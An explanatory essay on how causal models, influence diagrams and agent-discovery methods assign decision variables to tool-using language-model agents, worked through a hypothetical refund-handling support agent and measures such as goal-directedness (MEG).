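# Which variables an AI agent controls: decisions, tools and other agents in causal models

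## Causal models, decisions and tool-using agents

A causal model describes a system as a set of variables with arrows between them, and a rule for how each variable depends on the variables that point to it. AI safety researchers use these models to study what an AI system has an incentive to do and what it can bring about. To apply one, they have to mark some variables as an agent's decisions and treat the rest as its environment. This is easy for a chess program, because its output is a move on the board. It is harder for a language model, because it outputs text that other software may act on. Suppose a shop connects a language model to its payment system, and a customer who writes in to complain gets a refund. A parser turned the model's text into a request, and a second model may have checked the request before the money was sent. Researchers could treat the text, the request or the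 payment as the agent's action, and the size of the agent's effect depends on which one they choose.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The exact version of a causal model is the structural causal model, which owes its usual form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four parts. The first is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model explains. The second is a set of exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, which represent whatever the modeller left out. The third is a set of functions, which determine the value of each endogenous variable from its exogenous variable and its parents (the variables with an arrow into it). The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. All the chance in the model comes from this distribution,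 because the functions determine everything else once the exogenous variables have their values. The arrows may not form a loop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a homely case, a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1. The arrow from Gas level to Flame means that, for some setting of the other variables, changing the gas level from outside would change the flame. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. Gas level affects the meat only through Flame, but a model without Flame would have an arrow straight from Gas level to Meat cooked. Similarly, a modeller who leaves out the software between a language model and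 a bank account would draw an arrow straight from one to the other.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high, the igniter is on and there is meat on the grill, but somebody forces the flame to low. The modeller replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the change follows the arrows only from Flame to its effects.

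Conditioning on a variable differs from intervening on it. If a cook sees a low flame, she can infer from the equations that the knob is at low, so P(Gas knob = 1 | Flame = 1) = 1. If she instead forces the flame to low, she learns nothing about the knob, so P(Gas knob = 1 | do(Flame = 1)) = P(Gas knob = 1).

A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function, which can change how the variable responds without fixing its value. For example, a regulator that caps the flame at medium makes Flame the smaller of 2 and Gas level × Igniter, so the flame still goes up and down with the knob over part of the range. An ordinary "hard" intervention is the special case in which the new function is a constant. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) also let a soft intervention add or remove parents, so a variable can start to depend on something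 it did not depend on before.

The do() operator alone can't answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, borrows an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you guess heads and lose. The interventional effect of guessing heads over tails is zero, since either guess wins half the time. But the coin landed tails, so guessing tails would have won the money. To answer a counterfactual question, you first use what happened to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables (here, how the coin fell), then intervene, then compute the result. Interventional probabilities are enough to answer a policy question, such as how often refunds will follow if the model asks for them, but not enough to determine what caused a particular refund.

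### Decisions in influence diagrams and causal games

A structural causal model doesn't mark which variables are choices. Influence diagrams add this information by sorting variables into three types: decision variables, drawn as squares; utility variables, drawn as diamonds, which measure how well the agent does; and chance variables, drawn as circles, which cover everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility variable represents causal influence, as in a structural causal model. An arrow into a decision is called an information arrow and means that the agent knows the parent's value when it decides. If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent chooses without seeing its value.

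Unlike the other variables, decisions also have no probability distributions specified in the model. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) omits them because decisions come from outside the model. The agent supplies a decision rule, or policy, which maps what it observes to what it chooses, possibly with some randomness. Everitt and colleagues show that adding this rule turns the diagram and its functions into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions work as they do in the grill example.

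In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say that a decision must at least be a variable that could go more than one way and that has consequences. In their example, Mr Jones can turn his sprinkler on or leave it off, which affects the grass. The choice can have causes and be predictable. They add a condition about adaptation, which requires experiments on the rules themselves. They also treat agency as relative to a "frame", which the model's variables define. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in a model of sprinkler and grass, though he can still walk around his garden, which that model leaves out.

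*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why it matters which variable a causal model marks as the decision. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is slippery, so its new position (X) matches the choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Choosing right instead of left therefore raises the probability by 0.4. If someone instead intervenes on the position by placing the mouse on a square, it gets the cheese with probability 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left, a difference of 0.8. The paper treats D as the decision, which is sensible because the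 mouse doesn't choose whether it slips. A modeller who treated X as the decision would overestimate the effect of the mouse's choice by a factor of two.

An influence diagram with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, is called a causal game. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. Their calculations give the two temperaments equal probability. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job. No information arrow runs from the worker's temperament to the hiring decision. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy.

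In one equilibrium of this game (a set of decision rules from which no agent gains by deviating alone), lazy workers never go to university, hard-working ones go half the time, and the firm hires every graduate. An observer who learns that a worker went to university can conclude that the worker is hard-working and has a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. If a worker is forced to go, the expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, because temperament comes before the decision and the intervention gives no evidence about it. Predicting a payoff of 4 for workers who are forced to go would wrongly treat their attendance as evidence that they are hard-working.

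In games, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether the other agents know about it when they choose their own rules. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. In the equilibrium above, the firm hires non-graduates with probability 0.8. If it keeps that rule, the expected payoff is 3.5 for lottery graduates and 4 for the others, or 3.75 overall. If the firm learns of the lottery before choosing its rule, it will see that a degree now carries no information about temperament. Its best reply is then to hire everyone, which raises the worker's expected payoff to 4.25. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. They represent pre-policy interventions with mechanism variables, extra variables that stand for the rules by which the other agents respond.

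### One turn of a tool-using agent

A language model on its own maps its input text, called the context, to an output. An AI agent does everything else through ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness builds the model's input, reads its output, applies permissions and runs tools, which are programs or services that the model can request by name.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response. The response contains either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs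 it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a turn. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation. Each output of the model therefore depends on a context that earlier outputs helped to shape and that the harness has selected and sometimes condensed.

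Between a request and its execution there is a translation. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes a tool by its name, its description, its parameters and an executable function. The model produces only a name and some arguments; the surrounding system runs the function on the arguments and puts the result into the context. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs* (2026) writes the whole passage as one formula:

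F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α)))

Here α is the part of the context that holds the request, R parses it into values a program can use, A is the program function, and R⁻¹ turns the return value back into text for the model to read. A fault in R can alter or lose a request even when the model's text was correct.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes permissions that let an action go ahead automatically, require approval for it, or forbid it. The paper separates permissions from the sandbox, which limits what running code can reach, because either can fail while the other holds. Codex offers some support for this separation. According to Bolin, its sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

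Writers in this area use the word "agent" inconsistently, and each usage puts the boundary between agent and environment in a different place. Bolin calls the harness "our agent". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction. For example, "the agent executed the command" is true if the agent includes the harness but false if the agent is the model alone.

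Even the model's output takes some work to turn into a variable. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) defines a structural causal model for a language-model agent. The state is the current prompt plus the model's parameters, the action is a function of the state and some noise, and the next state is a function of the state, the action and more noise. But the action is a string of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), and what the agent does is "often implicit in the strings". In the paper's example, a model playing an adventure game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. The paper therefore adds a variable for the meaning of the action, which depends on both the string and the state. Similarly, in a support agent, "refund" as a value of the model's output groups many different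 strings, and somebody has to decide which strings count.

### The refund example

The calculations use a hypothetical support agent. A customer writes to a shop, the harness searches the shop's files for relevant text, and a language model reads the message and the text and outputs either a refund or a refusal. If the output is a refund, the harness tries to turn it into a call to the payment service. A second agent reviews the call, and the service pays only if that agent approves.

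| Variable | What it stands for | Parents | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | the customer's message | none | left open |
| K | the retrieved text | C | left open |
| D | the model's output: refund or refuse | C, K | the model's decision rule, left open |
| X | the call that leaves the harness: refund or none | D | after D = refund, a refund call with probability 0.9; after D = refuse, none |
| V | the second agent's verdict: approve or reject | X | after a refund call, approve with probability 0.8; with no call, reject |
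| Y | payment of the refund: yes or no | X, V | yes if X = refund and V = approve, otherwise no |

The arrows from C and K into D are information arrows. As a structural causal model, the example needs an exogenous variable for X that equals 1 with probability 0.9 and one for V that equals 1 with probability 0.8. The first accounts for badly formed output, timeouts and anything else that makes the harness lose a request. The second agent never approves without a call, but the arrow from X to Y is still needed because no money would move if somebody forced V to "approve" when no call had gone out. The second agent's rule is fixed here, so V behaves as a chance variable. If that agent had its own goals and its rule were left open, V would become a decision in a causal game.

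Take the model's output as the action. Setting D from outside overrides C and K, so the model's own decision rule drops out of the calculation, and what remains is the chain from D to Y:

P(Y = yes | do(D = refund)) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

After do(D = refuse), the probability of a payment is 0, so the output changes that probability by 0.72. Out of 1,000 outputs that ask for a refund, we expect about 900 to lead to calls and 720 to payments, because the harness loses about 100 requests and the second agent turns down about 180.

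In this model, the shop could get the same number from its logs, because C and K affect Y only through D, and P(Y = yes | D = refund) is also 0.72. The two numbers can differ if the second agent also reads the customer's message, which adds an arrow from C to V. Suppose half of all messages report a damaged item, and the model grants refunds on 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that the second agent approves calls at a rate of 0.95 for damaged items and 0.65 for others. Forcing the output to "refund" for every customer still gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, since the two approval rates average 0.8. But in the logs, 80 per cent of the refund outputs concern damaged items, so the payment rate after such an output is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.801. This rate overestimates the output's effect because the customer's message influences both the model and the second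 agent.

Return to the original arrows, and take the call as the action. An intervention on X skips the harness's translation step:

P(Y = yes | do(X = refund)) = 0.8

With do(X = none) the probability is 0, so the effect of the call is 0.8. Both 0.72 and 0.8 are correct, because they are effects of different variables in the same system. The phrase "the agent's effect on refunds" is ambiguous until someone specifies what the agent's action is. A manager who took 0.8 as the effect of the model's output would budget for 80 too many payments per 1,000 requests.

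The two figures also respond differently to repairs. If an engineer fixes the parser so that 99 per cent of refund outputs become calls, the effect of the output rises from 0.72 to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, while the effect of the call stays at 0.8. The repair is a soft intervention on X, because it changes the rule that determines X but X still depends on D. Anyone who places the action at D has to report that the agent's influence over refunds has grown by a tenth, even though the language model is unchanged.

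## How decision variables are marked and found

The refund figures of 0.72 and 0.8 apply when somebody forces a variable to take a value. A shop that deploys a support agent instead lets the model read each message and choose its output. A modeller can represent this choice in a graph as an intervention, which cuts the decision off from its causes, or as a decision rule, which keeps those causes as information for the agent. Each form loses something, and both assume that somebody has already identified the decision variable, which is the hard part when the system consists of a model, a harness and a second model.

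### Interventions and decision rules

A causal graph splits the joint probability of its variables into one factor per variable. For the refund agent:

P(C, K, D, X, V, Y) = P(C) × P(K | C) × P(D | C, K) × P(X | D) × P(V | X) × P(Y | X, V)

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines an intervention as the removal of a factor. To find the effect of do(D = refund), the modeller deletes P(D | C, K) and sets D to "refund" in the factors that remain. To represent the choice as a rule, the modeller replaces P(D | C, K) with the rule π(D | C, K) and keeps the arrows from C and K. Removing a factor makes sense only if the distribution comes with a causal graph, so the shop can't work out an intervention's effect from its logs alone.

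Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, starts with interventions that set a variable to a fixed constant and extends them to conditional actions and stochastic policies. The refund agent shows why a constant isn't enough. In one variation, half of all messages report a damaged item, and the second agent also reads the message, approving 95 per cent of calls for damaged items and 65 per cent of the rest. A model that requests a refund exactly when the item is damaged produces a payment in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.4275 of all cases. A model that tosses a coin requests as many refunds but produces a payment in only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 of cases. The effect of do(D = refund) is 0.72 for both models, because it averages over the messages.

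*Subjective Causality* (2024) describes actions in a form between an intervention and a rule. Its primitive actions are interventions, and it builds further actions from them with "if", "then" and "else". One such action is "if the item is damaged, set D to refund, else set D to refuse", which reduces to a single intervention once the facts are known. The condition can be any formula in the model's language, even one about something the agent can't see. In an influence diagram, by contrast, the information arrows restrict a rule to what the agent observes.

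An intervention also discards any evidence the choice gives about its causes. This was correct in the university example, because forced attendance is no evidence of a worker's temperament. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is correct in Newcomb's problem. A player may take an opaque box, or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Conditioning on the choice gives an expected $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Intervening on the choice reverses the ranking. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes do(ACT = onebox) as removing the correlation between the act and the predisposition behind it. The contents of the opaque box then don't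 depend on the choice, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this debate is misplaced. They say the dispute depends on whether one conditions on an event E (the player takes one box) or on an event I, an action to bring E about. This is the same as the distinction between seeing a low flame on the grill and forcing one. Hitchcock (2016) concludes from their paper that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions, and extends the analysis to stranger cases involving crystal balls and time travellers.

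A decision rule keeps the link between message and choice, but until somebody supplies the rule, nobody can compute how often refunds happen or what a refund implies about the message. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also allows for a hidden state that the agent can't access but that may influence both its decision and the outcome. An information arrow can't represent this influence, because it would mean that the agent sees the state. For example, a supplier might silently replace the language model with a newer version, which would change the outputs even though nothing the model reads would mention the replacement.

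The statistician Philip Dawid represents observation and intervention in one diagram by adding a node, called a decision node or regime indicator, that shows which of the two the data come from. Dawid (2014) considers this more straightforward than rival approaches because it needs only a small extension to standard statistics, without potential responses or deterministic functions. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, points out that the approach avoids counterfactual quantities. A shop could use it to estimate how often refund requests lead to payments, but not to determine whether a particular customer whom the model refused would otherwise have got the money.

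None of these forms represents why the agent follows one rule rather than another. An earlier paper by Dawid, from 2002, came close to doing so. According to Kenton and colleagues, it gives every variable a parameter variable that determines its distribution. Dawid acknowledged that the parameter variables could be linked but did not consider those links. Kenton and colleagues use them to find agents.

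### Rules that respond to other rules

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because the rock would be no larger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues prefer this definition to an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which tests whether a goal gives a compressed description of what the system does. That test uses only actual behaviour, so it may count the rock as an agent, since the rock reduces the flow as well as anything could. The test is also hard to apply when the system makes a single two-way choice, because there is hardly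 anything to compress.

To make the idea exact, they add a mechanism variable for each ordinary, or "object-level", variable. The mechanism of D, written D̃, determines how D depends on its object-level parents. In the mouse example, U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the probability p that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable, and mechanisms may also have arrows to one another. Unlike object-level arrows, the arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, because in a game each player's decision rule may depend on the other's.

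An intervention can change a mechanism or only the variable that the mechanism governs. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares again and again, and the mouse learns only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention changes the ice or the cheese in every round, so the mouse can adapt. An object-level intervention changes something in one round after the learning has settled, too late for the mouse to adapt. These correspond to the pre-policy and post-policy interventions in the job-market game. The experimenter measures a mechanism by watching many rounds and recording how often each outcome occurs.

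The chance of getting the cheese after choosing right is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and after choosing left it is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The first minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). So right is better when p and q are both above or both below one half, left is better when one is above and the other below, and the choice makes no difference when either equals one half.

| p (position follows choice) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if right | Cheese if left | Best rule |
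|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

Moving the cheese (q from 0.9 to 0.1) changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way (p from 0.75 to 0.25) also changes the rule, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. In the last row, q is lowered only to 0.6 and the mouse still goes right, so experimenters who tried only this change could wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is.

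Arrows between mechanisms violate the independence of causal mechanisms, an assumption that most work on causal machine learning relies on. Under this assumption, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The dependence of temperature on altitude fits this well, because the same physical law applies in flat and mountainous countries. The mouse violates both parts, because its rule changes when the cheese moves, and someone who has seen it go right every day can guess where the cheese usually is.

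### From experiments to labels

Algorithm 1, the first of the two, finds the arrows. To test for an arrow from W to V, it holds every other variable fixed by intervention, varies W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. It repeats this test for every ordered pair of variables, including mechanism variables. If the result isn't a proper mechanised model, for instance because a variable has two mechanisms, the algorithm returns an error.

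An arrow between mechanisms isn't enough to identify an agent's goal. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Algorithm 1 separates the two using structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, an experimenter could give the mouse cheese with probability one half in every round, wherever it stands. The change has to go through the mechanism because the agent must be able to find out about it and adapt.

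The arrow from W̃ to Ṽ counts as terminal if it passes two tests:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the children of W no longer respond to W. This shows that W matters for its own sake, and not only for what it leads to.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when the children of V no longer respond to V. This shows that V adapts because of its consequences.

In the mouse example, U has no children, so the first test has nothing to cut and the mouse's rule still responds to the cheese's location. For the second test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position random, whatever it chooses. The choice then can't affect whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is therefore terminal. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first test because, once getting the cheese no longer depends on position, the mouse has no reason to respond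 to the ice.

The second test matters for software. Suppose the shop's parser and its payment service share a code library, so updating the payment service also changes the parser. An experimenter would find an arrow from the payment mechanism to the parser's mechanism. But the parser would change in the same way even if nothing used its output, so the arrow isn't terminal and the parser doesn't qualify as an agent.

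Algorithm 2 uses the arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. It then drops the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows. For the mouse, this gives D as the decision, X as a chance variable and U as the utility, which is the influence diagram a sensible modeller would have drawn by hand. The labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out U, for instance, its parent X becomes the utility.

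### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a system is a causal game and meets five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its exact diagram, with the correct arrows, decisions, utilities and division into agents.

1. Agents are separate and have something to play for. Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can reach without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting graph must be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
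2. Whatever the mechanism interventions, every agent chooses the best response in every situation in which it might have to decide.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so an agent doesn't switch between two equally good rules without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. For every variable, the experimenter can set the mechanism to any deterministic function of the variable's parents.

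The proof uses each assumption to show that a decision D with a path to a utility U gets the right label. Because the experimenter can install any function, she can make every variable along the path copy D, so that U equals 1 when D equals 1. Because the agent optimises, it sets D to 1. When she then inverts the function for U, the agent switches D to 0, which gives the arrow from Ũ to D̃. If she instead cuts D off from its children, all decision rules have the same expected utility, and the tie-breaking order keeps the agent from switching. The arrow is therefore terminal, so D is labelled as a decision.

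The proof that a chance variable is never labelled a decision relies on the fourth assumption, which rules out such false positives by stipulation. Without the full set of assumptions, Algorithm 2 can still find a decision, provided that the model includes a utility or an intermediate variable the agent cares about enough, and that the agent can respond to interventions that change its best policy. But it may also label other variables as decisions.

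Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption restrictive and the others more benign. The first assumption fails when agents share a goal, and also when an agent's choice has no path to its own utility. Suppose a buyer can't inspect goods before ordering but knows how careful the supplier usually is. The supplier's general rule for quality affects its income, because the buyer responds to that rule when ordering. The quality of a particular batch affects the buyer's satisfaction but has no path to the supplier's income from that batch. In a game with this structure, Algorithm 2 wrongly labels the supplier's decision and utility as chance variables.

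For AI systems, the second assumption looks at least as demanding. If a trained system overlooks an opportunity, it hasn't played its best response, and the experimenter won't find an arrow that should be there. The method can also require too many experiments. The refund example has six variables, so its mechanised version has twelve, with 12 × 11 = 132 possible arrows to test. Even if every variable and every mechanism had only two settings, each test could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of the other ten variables, or about 135,000 comparisons in all. Real customer messages have far more than two values. More efficient search methods exist, with trade-offs between speed and assumptions, but at present the algorithms are more useful as thought experiments about a system whose workings the modeller knows.

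### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Humans pass the test easily, because they usually adapt when told that their actions now have different effects. Thermostats are less clear. If a technician changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

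They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way. During training, the policy changes if the environment changes, so the training process is an agent. After training, the policy is frozen. It still reacts to what it observes, but it generally won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, in which case it isn't an agent on its own. They accept that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

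A language model with fixed weights is also a frozen policy, but people can give it new information in its prompt. The definition's implications for such a model are inferred here, not based on an experiment. Suppose the shop's payment service accepts code A for a refund and code B to close the case, and an update swaps the two. If the shop doesn't tell the model, it will keep writing A for damaged items, like the thermostat with the altered heater, at least until the results of its calls show that something is wrong. If the shop updates the tool's description in the prompt, a capable model will write B instead, so its behaviour adapts to a change in what its output does even though its weights stay the same.

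Whether this makes the model an agent depends on how the modeller treats the description. If the description is an input to D, alongside the customer's message, the decision rule is the whole mapping from prompts to outputs. The weights fix that mapping, so D̃ hasn't changed, and the frozen model isn't an agent by this definition. The modeller could instead treat the description as background that stays the same from one customer to the next. The decision rule is then the mapping from customer messages to codes, which changed when the tool changed, so there is an arrow from the tool's mechanism to D̃. On this reading, the model adapts much as an employee does after reading a memo.

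The arrow would also have to be terminal, or lead to a variable that has a terminal arrow. To check, the shop could tell the model, truthfully, that the harness now discards every code it writes, and then swap the codes again. A system that adapts to get the refund would have no reason to follow the second swap. A language model might well follow it anyway, because it learned in training to write what the documentation specifies. Its response would then fail the second test and would not lead Algorithm 2 to label the output a decision, even though the model switches codes correctly after an update.

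### Goal-directedness without mechanisms

The problem with the tool description is an example of a more general one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right (S), moves towards it or away from it (D), and gets it or doesn't (T). An ordinary causal model has arrows from S to D, from S to T and from D to T. The same model can also be drawn with mechanism variables, and it then has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice. The algorithms find an agent only in the version with mechanism variables, although the two versions are essentially the same model.

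The repeated rounds partly answer the question, since a mechanism is whatever stays the same from one round to the next. But the modeller still decides what counts as a round. The tool description belongs to the background if a round is one customer, but it is something the model observes if a round is the whole period between two updates of the tool.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the question by working in ordinary causal models. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

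First, choose a candidate decision and a utility function. Second, for each level of expected utility that the system could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. This gives a range of predictions, from a system that pursues the goal perfectly, through one that acts at random, to one that fails as badly as possible. For a single decision, each of these policies chooses option d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]), where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal: it is zero for random behaviour and negative for a system that works against the goal. Third, pick the policy π′ from this range that best predicts the actual policy π, and compare it with a uniform guess over the n options:

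MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | parents of D) − log(1/n)]

The expectation is over how the system actually behaves, and if there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and getting it is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, which corresponds to β = log 2. Its expected log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, and one that moved at random would have a MEG of 0. When the goal is unknown, the modeller picks a target variable, such as T, and takes the highest MEG over all utility functions of that variable.

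The support agent also scores 0.19. In the original refund model, let half of all messages report damage, and let the model request refunds for 80 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose a payment is worth 1 if the item was damaged and −1 if it wasn't. A refund request then has an expected value of 0.72 or −0.72, a refusal is worth 0, and a suitable β again predicts the behaviour exactly. If an engineer repairs the parser, the output's effect on payments rises from 0.72 to 0.792, but the score stays at 0.19 because a slightly lower β gives the same prediction. The score would drop to 0 only if the harness lost every request. MEG therefore measures how well a goal explains the output, and it can't replace a measure of how much the output influences.

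MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where a simulated agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they made the policy more random, its score with respect to the true reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. They also scored optimal policies for goals of different sizes. The score fell from 37.8 for a goal of one square to 16.8 for three squares, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they had the algorithm search for the goal instead of using the true reward, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its path well. For the one-square goal, the search found a score of only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. The measure is defined as the maximum score over possible goals, but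 the search uses a neural network and guarantees only a lower bound.

The measure can be computed, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness where the algorithms of Kenton and colleagues give a yes or no. Its usefulness still depends on choosing the right variables. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. For the support agent, the target has to be a later effect of its actions, such as the payment.

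MEG also describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was observed. An idealised thermostat that switches a heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm, and so always keeps the room comfortable, gets the maximum score for the goal of comfort. If a technician turns the heater into a cooler, the same thermostat makes the room uncomfortable every time but still gets the maximum score, because MEG as defined gives perfect failure the same score as perfect success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance could expose the change. They also suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that merely happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

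## Where the line between agent and environment can be drawn

The experiments of Kenton and colleagues and the goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues both start from a list of variables. For a language model that acts through software, choosing this list includes drawing a boundary between the agent and its environment. Anything the agent sends across the boundary is its action, and anything it receives is an observation. Moving the boundary changes which variable counts as the decision, how large its effect is and sometimes which behaviour is optimal, even though the software runs as before.

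### Five boundaries for the refund agent

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under the narrowest boundary, each token is an action and the text so far is the observation. Under a slightly wider one, the completed output D is a single action. If the agent includes the harness, its action is the call X that leaves the harness. If it also includes the tools, among them the payment service, its action is the payment Y. The second agent is still outside this boundary, so its verdict is an observation that arrives between the call and the payment. The widest boundary includes the whole deployment, with the second agent, and excludes only the customer and the rest of the world.

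Where the line is drawn also affects what the agent observes. If the agent is the model alone, it observes the customer's message and the retrieved text. If the agent includes the harness, it observes the message and the shop's files, and the search for relevant text is part of its own processing.

To compare the five boundaries, suppose again that the model requests refunds for 80 per cent of customers with damaged items, and that the second agent sees only the call. For the token boundary, suppose also that each output begins with a token indicating a refund or a refusal. The model completes the request after 95 per cent of refund tokens and never makes one after a refusal token.

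| What belongs to the agent | Its action | Probability of payment if somebody forces the action to "refund" | How often the agent takes this action for damaged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model, token by token | the opening token | 0.684 | 84.2% |
| the model, output by output | the output D | 0.72 | 80% |
| model and harness | the call X | 0.8 | 72% |
| model, harness and tools | the payment Y | 1 | 57.6% |
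| the whole deployment | the payment Y | 1 | 57.6% |

In every row, the last two numbers multiply to 0.576, the share of customers with damaged items who get their money. As the boundary moves outwards, the action becomes more effective and the agent takes it less often. The harness and the second agent stop 28 per cent of the model's requests. These are failures in the environment if the line is drawn at the output, but if it is drawn around the deployment, the agent itself refuses 42.4 per cent of customers with damaged items, partly at random. A company that sells the language model will probably prefer the first description, and a consumer organisation will probably prefer the second.

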